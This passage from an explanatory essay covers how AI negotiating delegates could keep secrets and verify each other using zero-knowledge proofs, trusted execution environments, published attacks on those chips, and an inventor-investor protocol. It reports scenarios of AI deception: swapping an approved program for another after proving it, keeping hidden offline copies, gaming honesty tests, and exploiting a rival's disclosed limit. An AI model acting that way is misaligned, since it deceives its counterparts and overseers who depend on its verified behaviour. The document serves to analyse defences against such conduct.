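Most claims are about data, so the prover must first fix which data it means. It does this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a value that works like a sealed envelope. The commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can tell what is inside, and binding, so that the prover can't later open it to show something else.

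Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, build a commitment from the same arithmetic. The parties start with two random public numbers, say 2 and 3. To commit to the digit 0, a delegate publishes a random power of 2, and to commit to 1, it publishes a random power of 3. To open the commitment, it reveals the exponent.

Suppose the delegate publishes 12. This is 3⁴, so the envelope might contain a 1, but it is also 2¹⁰, so the envelope might just as well contain a 0. A delegate that sealed a 1 knows the exponent 4. To pass the 1 off as a 0, it would have to find the exponent 10, which with large numbers would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem.

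A delegate commits to a longer number one binary digit at a time. Say Ana has set aside $2,000 for the fence. In hundreds of dollars that is 20, or 10100 in binary. Ben's delegate is ready to sign a contract under which Ana pays $1,800, but first it needs proof that her budget covers this. A five-digit binary number is at least 18 exactly when its leading digit is 1 and at least one of the next three digits is also 1. Ana's delegate can show that the leading digit is 1 with a Schnorr proof that it knows the exponent of a power of 3. It must then show that at least one of the next three digits is 1 without revealing which.

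Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers found a way to do this in 1994. Ana's delegate runs three Schnorr proofs side by side, one for each digit. Ben's delegate sends a single challenge, which Ana's delegate may divide among the three. Ana's delegate fakes two of the proofs by choosing their challenges in advance, say 6 and 9, and working backwards. If Ben's delegate then sends 3, the parts must add up to 3 modulo 11, so the third must be 10. Ana's delegate couldn't prepare for that number, so it can answer only if it knows the exponent. Ben's delegate sees three valid proofs and can't tell which is genuine.

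This shows that the number in the envelope is at least 18, but any delegate can put 20 in an envelope. Ana's bank could connect the number to real money by signing a statement of her balance. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Ana's delegate would then prove that it holds a statement signed by the bank with a balance of at least $1,800, while keeping the statement secret. Bamberger and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone proves they are old enough to use a service without revealing their name or birthday. They also mention a product that the bank ING launched in 2017, which shows that a customer's finances fall within a required range without revealing the exact figures.

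### From digits to any computation

These methods also work for any calculation that the prover can write as a circuit, as in Yao's method. The prover commits to the digit on every wire. For each gate, it then proves that the committed digits match one of the gate's few valid combinations of inputs and output, without revealing which one. Canetti and colleagues extended the either-or proof to handle whole combinations of digits.

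So any claim has a zero-knowledge proof if a computer could efficiently check the evidence for it. The prover commits to the evidence, runs the checking program on its own machine, and proves gate by gate that the program accepted. The evidence could be a bank statement, the solution to a puzzle, or a formal mathematical proof that a secret program obeys a rule. The prover's work grows with the size of the calculation, so proofs about large language models are very slow.

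### Being bound by a rule that nobody else has seen

In economics, a mechanism is a rule, such as an auction, that turns people's reports into an outcome. Whoever runs a mechanism normally publishes it in advance so that participants can check that it is fair and, later, that it was followed. But publishing the rule can reveal its author's secrets.

Canetti and colleagues start with a seller who posts a price. Suppose the seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to value the item at any amount between $0 and $100. The most profitable price is then halfway between the seller's cost and $100. A buyer who knows this and sees a price of $70 can work out that the cost is $40, which may be a trade secret.

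The seller could give the price to a trusted mediator instead. Goethe tried this to find out how much his publisher valued one of his poems. He left a secret price with his lawyer and asked the publisher to make an offer. Under this scheme, the publisher would buy the poem at the secret price unless his offer was below it, so he could do no better than to offer what the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount without revealing how much he valued the poem.

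Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with cryptography. Their protocol has three steps:

1. *Commit.* The seller publishes a commitment to its rule, with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule has certain promised properties.
2. *Report.* The buyer states a valuation.
3. *Run.* The seller announces the outcome, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces this outcome from the buyer's report.

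In the simplest case, the rule is a single price. If the buyer's valuation meets the price, the seller opens the commitment and they trade. If not, the seller proves that the sealed price is higher than the valuation, and the buyer learns nothing else about the price. When a seller offers two items to a buyer who wants only one, the price of the unsold item stays secret even after the sale.

The proof in the first step matters because some pricing rules reward lying. Suppose a seller charges one price for a 50% chance of getting an item and a second price for the remaining 50%. A buyer gets nothing if half their reported valuation is below the first price. If half their reported valuation is at least as high as each price, they pay both and get the item for certain. If the first price is $60 and the second is $20, a buyer who values the item at $100 and says so gets nothing, because $50 is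 less than $60. By claiming $120, the same buyer gets the item for $80 and gains $20. Canetti and colleagues show that a buyer can never gain by lying under this rule exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that the two sealed prices are in this order before the buyer reports anything.

They set four requirements for such a protocol:

- *Implementing*: if the seller follows the instructions, the outcome is the one its rule prescribes, and every check succeeds.
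- *Committing*: whatever a dishonest seller tries, either the outcome comes from a rule that has the promised properties and that the seller fixed before seeing any reports, or a check fails. The chance of an exception is tiny.
- *Hiding*: if two such rules give the same outcome, the buyer can barely do better than a coin toss at telling which of them the seller used.
- *Computationally unobtrusive*: honest parties need little more computation than they would with a public rule, even when they are guarding against someone with vastly more computing power.

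The main theorem is that protocols meeting all four requirements exist for any rule a program can carry out, with limits on the program's length and running time that the parties set in advance. It assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, as internet security already does, and that the parties have a source of public random numbers that neither controls. The simple pricing examples need so little computation that a smartwatch could run them, while the general construction uses heavier cryptography. The pricing examples rely on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which large quantum computers could solve, so they would need different mathematics if such computers arrived.

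The theorem is relevant to the LessWrong debate about merging, where the sceptic argued that one AI could show its promise was real only by exposing its successor's source code. An AI could instead commit to the code and prove that it contains the promise, without revealing the code. This helps parties who want to be bound by a rule but keep it private.

But the protocol protects only the party that sets the rule, since the buyer reports a valuation openly. In the Danish sugar-beet auction, by contrast, the rule was public and the bids were secret. Canetti and colleagues say that the two approaches can be combined, but hiding the reports gives the players new moves and so new ways to threaten each other. A cryptographic commitment also exposes a seller who breaks the rule, but someone else still has to impose a penalty.

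### Checking a secret program

In another forum proposal, an agent, A, wants to convince B that it is trustworthy without showing its source code. A encrypts the code in a way that lets B compute on it without decrypting it. B runs a test on the encrypted code and gets an encrypted yes or no, which A decrypts and returns. The writer acknowledged a serious weakness in this scheme. A can see that B is getting only one bit, but can't see which question it answers, so B might test whether A gives in to blackmail instead of whether it is trustworthy. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because both sides agree on the question and A runs the test itself.

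Model checking is an established way to prove that a system behaves correctly in every possible run, whereas testing covers only some of them. The checker normally has to read a description of the system. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this, with a working prototype for certain kinds of program. The description stays hidden behind a cryptographic commitment, and only the rule the system must obey is public.

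Suppose Ana's delegate needs assurance that Ben's won't stall until she gives in. To prove that its secret negotiating program can't stall forever, Ben's delegate publishes a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state the program could be in. The number must fall whenever the program stalls and must never rise. Since the number can't go below zero, the program can stall only a limited number of times.

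The ranks are public, but the program's moves from state to state are secret. Both delegates list every conceivable move that would break the pattern, such as a stall from one state with rank 3 to another. Ben's delegate then has to prove that its program makes none of the moves on the list. It encodes the program as a polynomial that equals 1 for every move the program can make and 0 for every other move. It then commits to this polynomial and proves that the polynomial equals 0 for every move on the list.

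This version works for any program with a finite number of states, but it could handle only about 4,000 states within two hours. A second version accepts only programs that follow linear rules on whole numbers. It verified a model, with about two million states, of the procedure computers use to obtain network addresses. The proof took 25 minutes to produce and three minutes to check. The computing resources this version needs depend on the number of conditions to prove, which can be large even for a small system. A scheduler for five processes had only about 1,200 states but more than 38,000 conditions, and the prover ran out of memory.

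A language model is very different from these programs, but the method might suit a small program that checks the model's outgoing offers and blocks any above a fixed limit.

The public part of the proof can also leak information. If only one program fits the published rule and ranks, anyone can reconstruct it, and Berrang and colleagues leave open how to choose specifications that avoid this. In the example, the starting rank reveals an upper limit on how often Ben's delegate will stall, which a bargainer would rather keep secret. The delegate could use higher ranks than necessary, but that would weaken its assurance. Some programs that obey the rule have no proof of this form, so failing to produce one is not evidence that a program breaks the rule.

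### The program in the proof and the program that acts

Ben's delegate could commit to a program, prove that it never stalls, and then use a different program to negotiate. The proof would still be valid because it concerns only the committed program.

The same problem arises when an agent hands over its code. In an online discussion of conflict between advanced AIs, a reader asked how one AI could tell whether it had received a true copy of another or a fake. One of the writers replied that they knew of no research on code-reading agents that explained how an AI could get enough evidence that a copy was real. They had assumed that advanced AIs might find a way, but acknowledged that these AIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other. Another reader pointed out that an AI might also keep other copies offline, set to start on a certain date.

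*Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) examines a commercial version of the problem, in which a company publishes test results for one AI model but serves its customers another. South compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A company might give a model safety training that somewhat reduces its performance, publish the safety results, and then serve the version without that training.

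In South's system, the company publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights and proves that the model with this fingerprint produced the test results. A customer who doubts a later answer can demand proof that the same model gives that answer to that question. Generating a proof takes much longer than generating an answer, so the company answers immediately and supplies a proof only if someone challenges the answer.

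Such a proof shows that the company has a model that can give the answer, but not that it used this model when it answered. South argues that enough varied challenges would mostly solve this problem. Suppose a company secretly uses a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, and each of these differs from the answer the advertised model would have given. Fifty random challenges would then have about a 92% chance of catching it.

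This works well for a service that answers thousands of similar questions. But a delegate may face one decision that matters more than all the others combined, and it could run the approved program until that decision and then deviate from it.

For decisions like that, the other side can insist on a proof with every action. In the last step of Canetti and colleagues' protocol, the buyer accepts an outcome only with proof that the committed rule produced it, so it doesn't matter what other software the seller runs. Ana's delegate could likewise ignore any offer without proof that Ben's committed program generated it. But this covers only actions that need her delegate's acceptance. If Ben's delegate learns about Ana's house sale, it can tell an estate agent without first proving anything. Trusted hardware takes a different approach, in which a chip certifies which program it is running.

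### Claims that nobody can state precisely

A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement precise enough for a computer to check. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a company could prove to a regulator that its auction complies with the law while keeping the details secret, but only if someone can express the law formally. They accept that formalizing the law may be too difficult or costly, and that a regulator who cares about the spirit of the law may have to look at the auction itself.

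Good intentions present the same difficulty. Nobody has formally defined them, so a delegate can't prove it has them. It can prove narrower things, such as that its program never offers more than a certain amount or that it scored 95% on a particular honesty test. But South warns that a developer could train a model to do well on the chosen tests, so that it passes every check but is still a bad model. Ana's delegate can ask for proof that Ben's program never includes the date of her house sale in a message. It would need a separate proof that the program never hints that she is in a hurry, and someone would first have to define what counts as a hint.

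## Trusted execution environments: relying on a chip to keep the secret

Ana's and Ben's delegates could use a mediator after all if it were a program that both had read and that nobody could observe while it ran. An ordinary server won't work, because whoever runs it can read its memory and alter the program. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent both. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, about the program inside the TEE.

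*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes chip maker AMD's version. It protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software that creates and schedules virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. AMD's design assumes that the hypervisor is hostile.

### One session from start to finish

The delegates first agree on the code. Their program reads two lists of scores, adds them, outputs the name of the winning plan and erases the rest. Each delegate inspects the source code, builds the program on its own machine and calculates a fingerprint of the build. The builds must match byte for byte, since even a different timestamp inside a file would change the fingerprint.

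A cloud company then loads the program onto one of its servers. As the server loads each block of memory, a small security processor on the AMD chip hashes the block with its address and the fingerprint so far. The final fingerprint therefore depends on every byte and the loading order. The security processor also creates a random encryption key for this virtual machine alone. The chip uses it to encrypt whatever the program writes to memory, and the hypervisor never gets the key.

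Once it is running, the program generates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key that decrypts those messages. It then requests a report that contains the fingerprint, the version of the chip's internal software (its firmware), and 64 bytes that the program can fill as it likes. The program fills them with a single hash of both its public key and a random number that Ana's delegate has just sent. The random number shows that the report is new. The chip's security processor produces the report and signs it with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon at the factory, and AMD supplies certificates showing that the key is genuine. Ben's delegate gets its own report in the same way.

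Each delegate checks the certificates and the signature, which show only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. It then checks that the fingerprint matches the one it calculated itself, that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off, and that the 64 bytes are the ones it expects. If every check passes, the delegate encrypts its scores with the program's public key and sends them.

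Inside the TEE, the program can handle the scores as ordinary numbers. It adds them up to get 8, 11 and 9, and outputs the letter B. It needs no shares, triples or disguised comparisons, so a TEE runs much closer to normal speed than MPC does.

This also helps catch a delegate that proves things about one program and then runs another, because the chip's report contains a fingerprint of the program actually loaded. But the fingerprint only identifies the program, so the report will look valid even if the code has a flaw or a back door that both delegates missed. The fingerprint also covers only what the server loads at the start. An AI model's weights are usually in files that the program opens later, so the inspected code has to check the weights' fingerprint itself.

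The host still has some control. It can switch the machine off, and because it carries the messages, it could deliver one delegate's answer and withhold the other's. It can also see how long each operation takes. A program that ran longer when two plans were close would leak information, so its timing should not depend on secrets, much as an MPC protocol avoids branching on them.

### From the processor to the graphics chip

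An ordinary processor can easily add scores, but large AI models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which lie outside the processor's protected area. The host can tap the connection that carries data to the GPUs, and they have to hold the data unencrypted to work on it. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial protection for this data with its Hopper generation of chips. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) worked out how it operates on the H100, a Hopper chip, in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*.

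NVIDIA's GPU protection builds on a protected virtual machine of the kind just described. The GPU starts up with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine. It also produces a signed report, which a program inside the virtual machine checks before sending the GPU any work. Encrypted data then travels through shared memory that the host can read but not decrypt. The GPU decrypts the data into a protected region, which can take up about 90% of its memory and which the host cannot reach directly. The GPU wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

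Ana's delegate therefore checks the processor's report and relies on the program identified in that report to check the GPU's. The GPU protects data differently from the processor. NVIDIA doesn't encrypt the memory inside the GPU package while it is in use, because an attacker would have to open the package to reach it, which NVIDIA considers impractical.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, presentations and experiments, because the only open-source component was the driver's kernel module. NVIDIA's materials were inconsistent about which part of the GPU produces the attestation report. The largest models need several GPUs working together, but NVIDIA had disabled the protected mode for that setup at the time.

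### What each method asks the delegates to trust

| | MPC | Zero-knowledge proof | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the secret is | Split or scrambled among the parties | With its owner | In one machine, readable inside the chip |
| What protects it | Hard mathematical problems, enough honest parties, or both | Hard mathematical problems and, in some schemes, public random numbers that neither side controls | The chip's design, firmware and keys, physical security, and ordinary cryptography |
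| Who might break it | Parties who collude, or someone who solves the problems | Someone who solves the problems | The manufacturer, someone who finds a flaw, or someone who can touch the machine |

Asad and colleagues explain the last column in more detail. Anyone who uses AMD's system trusts that AMD put no back door in the chip, keeps its root keys safe and has written firmware that attackers can't exploit. They also trust the company that houses the server not to tamper with the hardware. That company usually runs the hypervisor as well, so the delegates have to trust it with the hardware while assuming it may attack them through the hypervisor.

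Asad and colleagues still consider this an improvement on ordinary cloud computing, where a customer has to trust all of the provider's software and staff. But compared with MPC, it adds assumptions that mathematics can't support, because users have to take the manufacturer's word that the chip is secure. Anyone can check the proof that Shamir's secret sharing hides a number. Every method also needs working software on each delegate's own machine, so mathematics alone can't guarantee the security of any of them.

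### Breaking in by hand

Two attacks in 2025 showed how much trusted execution environments depend on physical security. In both, researchers placed a small device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the first, Battering RAM. Their device cost less than 50 euros and gave access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. Intel and AMD had responded with software fixes to an attack the team published in 2024, but Battering RAM showed that the weakness was in the hardware. According to KU Leuven, an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

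The second attack worked on newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. With it they extracted from an Intel server, whose security status was fully up to date, the key used to authenticate attestations. They could then sign reports for programs running without protection. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, and ran a language-model service outside any TEE while it still passed the checks.

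Both attacks work because these servers' memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers varied the ciphertext with every write, but Chuang and colleagues explain that those TEEs could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on the server chips. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

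The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) declined to register Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and pointed to an optional mode on newer processors, which gives some protection against that attack by attaching a check value to data in memory. The check value detects changes, so it helps less against TEE.fail, which reads the traffic without altering it. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

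That position is consistent, but it doesn't suit everyone who uses the chips. Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting whoever operates the machine.

### Breaking in by software

Software attacks are harder for manufacturers to dismiss, because TEEs are meant to withstand a hostile host. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) redirected traffic inside the system, which caused AMD's security processor to set up its protections incorrectly. They could then read and change a virtual machine's protected memory and forge attestations. A malicious cloud company could do this without opening the server, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explained.

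A month after that attack became public, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) described how to extract, using software alone, the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. Milan was the first generation to give each firmware version a different key, so that someone who breaks into old firmware can't sign reports that appear to come from a newer version. Anyone who has the secret, however, can sign a report for any version.

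AMD said it saw no need to act because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. That does little to help a delegate checking reports remotely. Delegates normally guard against old flaws by requiring recent firmware, but a forger can fake the version number on Milan processors. A delegate could refuse to deal with these processors, since AMD's certificates show which family a chip belongs to. Shen and Qin report that AMD has issued updates for other software attacks on its security processor and processor code. These updates raise the version number, so delegates can require them.

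### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A valid attestation can still mislead if it describes a different machine from the one at the other end of the connection. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that the protocols for combining attestation with encrypted internet connections did not verify the server's identity. The protocols checked that a genuine chip was running the right program, but accepted any such machine. An attacker who has broken one TEE can therefore divert connections meant for any other TEE to the broken one. Unlike with MPC, Ana's delegate is exposed to compromised machines outside its own computation as well as to the parties in it.

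A second weakness is in the link between the report and the connection. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that send the report while the two sides are still setting up their encrypted connection. It analyses seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and in all seven an attacker could relay a report from another machine. One of the seven combines the server's public key with a random number from the client, which is what Ana's delegate checked in the session above.

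Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that where the report includes the server's key or certificate, the relay attack works only if a private key has leaked. Sardar and colleagues reply in effect that a key can leak without anyone touching the hardware, for instance if the software generates keys from poor random numbers. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. By September 2026 the company Privasys had switched to a safer method, but Sardar and colleagues judged that implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable.

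Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the finding but objects to headlines that declared the whole technology broken, because the researchers had broken a way of using attestation, not the chips. Anjuna has a commercial interest in the technology, but the distinction is sound. To fix the flaw, Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the connection is in place, when it can be tied to a secret that only the two ends share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system that ties the report to the current connection and separately checks who the server belongs to, without changes to existing applications.

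### Proving where the machine stands

If physical access is the main danger, it helps to confirm that the machine is in a guarded building. Ordinary attestation shows what is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signed statement, from a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. The protocol links the two statements so that both must come from the same physical machine. The data centre then serves as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

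Sakurai proposes a simpler check. Every major type of TEE gives its processor a unique identification number, which appears in the attestation or in the manufacturer's certificates. An organisation that runs a group of machines can sign a list of their numbers, and a delegate can check whether the number it receives is on the list. The check added about five thousandths of a second in tests, and a report relayed from a machine outside the group would fail it. Intel and AMD have their own endorsement schemes, but each works only with that company's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of where chips are located. Its members may inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each addition.

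All these schemes depend on the organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can access the machine's hardware, but KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to that access. Signing the machine's location also doesn't fix flaws in the chip's firmware.

Another defence is to split the secret between two chips. Ana's delegate could split its score of 7 into the shares 60 and 48, as before, and send one to a TEE with an Intel processor and the other to one with an AMD processor. The two machines would run an MPC protocol between them, and an attacker would have to break both to learn the score. The more it costs to break each machine, the more valuable a secret this can protect. This also brings back the heavy computation that TEEs avoid, so it suits a short calculation better than a large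 AI model. The two chips are not independent safeguards, because TEE.fail and Battering RAM each worked against both manufacturers' chips. The machines would therefore need different owners too.

### Why rivals are a hard case

A company that rents a cloud server to process its own records has no particular conflict of interest with the cloud provider. Two rival delegates are in a worse position, because the machine has to be on somebody's premises. If it is in Ben's house, then Ben, who would gain most from reading Ana's data, can also physically tamper with the machine. Moving it to Ana's house would give her the same opportunity to get at Ben's data.

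Each could keep a TEE at home and run only their own delegate in it. Neither would then have to send secrets to the other's machine, and the chips would only have to certify which programs were running. But Ben could extract the key from his own chip and use it to certify an honest program while running a dishonest one. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated much the same attack on BuilderNet, which uses TEEs to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars' worth each month. They showed that a dishonest operator could see confidential information and trade ahead of other users without being detected.

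The price of an attack gives only limited protection. Ana and Ben stand to gain $400 between them from the fence, so neither would sensibly spend $1,000 and several weekends on an interposer. But a stolen key still works after the first negotiation, so someone who expects to bargain thousands of times, or who sells forged attestations to others, can spread the cost over many negotiations or sales.

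The remaining option is to keep the hardware on a third party's premises, which brings back the mediator, though with a smaller job. The cloud company doesn't need to see the scores or be trusted to calculate honestly, but it has to keep people away from the hardware, install updates and refrain from attacking its own customers. For deciding who pays for a garden fence, any large provider would do, since none has a stake in the outcome. It is harder to find a neutral host for two governments, or for two companies that compete with the cloud provider itself. If they could agree on a room, they could put one machine there and both post guards.

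## AI agents bargaining inside sealed hardware

The program that Ana and Ben ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) only added up scores. They could instead load their delegates into the TEE and let them negotiate there. Each delegate would bring everything it knows, including the date of Ana's house sale, and the two could question each other and argue about the answers. A small program around them would control what comes out. If the delegates reach a deal, the program releases the terms. If they don't, it reports only that there is no deal and erases the conversation.

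*Facilitating Agreements without Information Disclosure* (Bires, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement, in which language models talk to each other on behalf of two parties but pass back only a limited part of what they learn. This is more flexible than the protocols described earlier, which need a formula that both sides have agreed on in advance. Those protocols required Ana and Ben to reduce their wishes to scores for three plans, but delegates that can talk might come up with a fourth, such as a hedge that Ana pays for and Ben trims.

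### Selling an idea without giving it away

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyses this design for an inventor who wants money from an investor. The name combines "AI" with "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). An investor won't pay for an idea without examining it, but after examining it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. One victim was John Harrison, the clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors work out their longitude. After he showed it to the officials in charge of the reward, they kept changing the conditions, and he was an old man before George III intervened and he got his money.

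Many inventors avoid Harrison's trouble by keeping quiet. Stephenson and colleagues cite research by Dushnitsky and Shaver on 1,600 start-ups, which found that many deals with investors never happen, possibly because the founders fear imitation. An ordinary NDA helps only after the secret has been misused, and only if the inventor can detect the misuse and prove it in court.

In the model, an invention is worth ω if the investor backs it. The inventor knows ω, while the investor knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the investor, the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of that value. If the inventor reveals any part of the invention, the investor can use that part without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing. For example, if 1 stands for $1 million, the invention is worth $500,000 and α₀ is 0.4, the inventor earns $200,000 alone, the investor earns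 nothing, and the remaining $300,000 is lost.

The paradox would disappear if the investor could look at the invention and then reliably forget it. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explores this idea by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and lets everyone see who has taken it. In one example, a US agent in the Soviet Union wants to defect and sell a list of American spies. The KGB won't buy the list without checking it, but has no reason to pay once it has read the names. If the KGB could commit to forgetting the names unless it paid, the agent could safely show it the list. A TEE can run a program that both sides have checked and that deletes what it has read. People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and an ordinary computer might keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun add that forgetting can speed up bargaining, because a bargainer that forgets past offers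 can't use them to build a reputation for stubbornness.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also protect an invention, but the investor would have to know what to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, when the product is actually an elephant. An agent that can see the whole product would notice the mismatch.

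### The NDAI protocol

The protocol has five steps:

1. *Learn the value.* The inventor finds out what the invention is worth.
2. *Delegate.* Both parties decide whether to send agents into the TEE. If either refuses, the inventor reveals nothing, as before.
3. *Set limits.* The investor gives its agent a maximum budget. The inventor gives its agent the invention, or as much of it as the hardware can safely protect.
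4. *Bargain.* The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they try to settle on a price. Either can walk away.
5. *Release or delete.* If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor together. Otherwise it erases everything.

The agents set the price P by Nash bargaining, a rule that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The inventor gains whatever the price adds to α₀ω, and the investor gains whatever is left of ω after paying:

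(P − α₀ω)(ω − P)

This product is largest when P is halfway between α₀ω and ω. The inventor's share of the value, θ, is therefore (1 + α₀)/2. In the example, θ is 0.7 and the price is $350,000. The inventor and the investor each earn $150,000 more than before.

Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the TEE is secure enough and the agents faithfully serve their principals, then in the only equilibrium, the inventor reveals everything and the investor pays this price.

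The proof assumes that the two sides split the gains evenly. But the investor's agent will know that the inventor could earn only $200,000 alone, so a tougher agent might offer $201,000 and refuse to go higher. The TEE hides the inventor's secrets from outsiders, but the investor's agent can still exploit them inside it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this danger with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated consumer negotiations. On a scale where 0 is the worst deal the principal would accept and 1 is the best available, a careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence in which the agent stated its limit, the average fell to 0.00. Liu had programmed the other side to exploit any limit it learned, which is harsher than most language models are today. Still, Ana's delegate can't assume that Ben's will be less harsh, so it can safely share private information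 only if the program in the TEE also fixes how to divide the gains, or if both sides have checked that neither agent will exploit what it learns.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

Attackers have repeatedly broken TEEs, so Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several, each run by a different company. Recovering the secret requires shares from at least k TEEs, so the companies themselves could steal it only if at least k of them conspired.

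Suppose that anyone watching would detect each company's breach with probability p, independently of the others, and that detection of any one breach costs every conspirator C. All k escape detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and each then gets an equal share of the secret's value, ω/k. The conspiracy doesn't pay as long as each member's expected gain is no greater than the expected penalty:

(1 − p)ᵏ · ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) · C

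Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that k TEEs can protect:

ω ≤ k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C / (1 − p)ᵏ

(The paper's own intermediate inequality uses pᵏ as the chance of detection, where it needs 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, but its final formula is right.)

If p is 0.5, a single TEE can protect a secret worth up to C, two can protect 6C, and three can protect 21C. The limit rises quickly because each extra conspirator makes detection more likely and takes a share of the proceeds. Three conspirators escape detection only one time in eight, which is odds of 7 to 1 against them, and each would get only a third of the secret's value.

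An even chance of detection is very optimistic. Stephenson and colleagues roughly estimate the chance at 0.5% for each company. They also assume that a conspiracy attracts extra attention, which raises the chance of catching three conspirators from 1.5% to 4.4%. The limit is then only 0.138C. They estimate C at $7.5 billion by assuming that five companies equally share a future confidential computing market worth $15 billion a year, and that a company caught stealing would lose all its business in that market. Three TEEs could then protect a secret worth about $1 billion, or about $340 million without the extra attention.

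Even these figures may be too high. According to KU Leuven, the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, and the limit approaches zero as p does. The penalty also deters only those with something to lose. A cloud company might fear for its business, but a technician who plans to retire on the proceeds has less reason to care what happens to the company. The limit applies to the total value of everything that one breach exposes, so the machines couldn't safely hold 2,000 inventions worth $1 million each at the same time.

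Splitting the secret also creates a practical problem, because the investor's agent has to read the invention to judge it. If one machine combines the shares, an attacker needs to break only that machine. Otherwise, the machines have to run the agent on the separate shares, which brings back the heavy computation.

If an invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor can reveal and sell only the part that stays within that limit. This works in the model because each part has its own value. It would suit a collection of recipes better than a single trick that takes one sentence to explain.

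### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider an investor's agent that aims for the right price but misses by a random amount. Two safeguards limit the damage. The budget stops the agent from paying more than the best possible invention would cost, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share.

The second safeguard causes many deals to fail. If the agent is equally likely to offer too much or too little, half of its offers are too low and those deals collapse, even if the errors are tiny.

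The budget does help when errors are larger. If the inventor working alone could earn 20% of the invention's value, θ is 0.6. Without a budget, the investor can then expect to gain only if errors stay below $400,000 in either direction. A budget raises that limit to $600,000.

If the agent's errors can be as large as 2θ in either direction, which is more than the best invention is worth, the investor's expected gain is (6 − 11θ)/24. This is positive only if θ is below 6/11. Since θ is (1 + α₀)/2, the investor should take part only if α₀ is below 1/11, meaning that the inventor could earn less than about 9% of the invention's value alone. If α₀ is 0.4, the investor would lose about $71,000 on average. Even if the inventor could earn almost nothing alone, the investor would gain about $21,000 on average, compared with $250,000 if the agent made no errors.

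Stephenson and colleagues call the mechanism "surprisingly robust" and conclude that it preserves most of the gains even when the agents are badly flawed. Their calculations support a weaker claim. The budget limits losses, and both sides can still benefit if the errors are moderate, but a mechanism that destroys half of all deals does not preserve most of the gains.

Small errors are easy to fix. If the agent never misses by more than $5,000, it can aim $5,000 too high and save every deal. Stephenson and colleagues examine this idea only for very large errors, and find that it helps the investor only if θ is below one half, which never happens under their split. They also assume that the size of the errors doesn't depend on the invention, but real agents would probably make their worst mistakes on complicated inventions.

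### Whether language models take advantage of the secrecy

The model also assumes that an inventor's agent will talk once talking is safe. But a language model can't detect what hardware it is running on. It has only the text it receives, and anyone could write that the hardware is secure.

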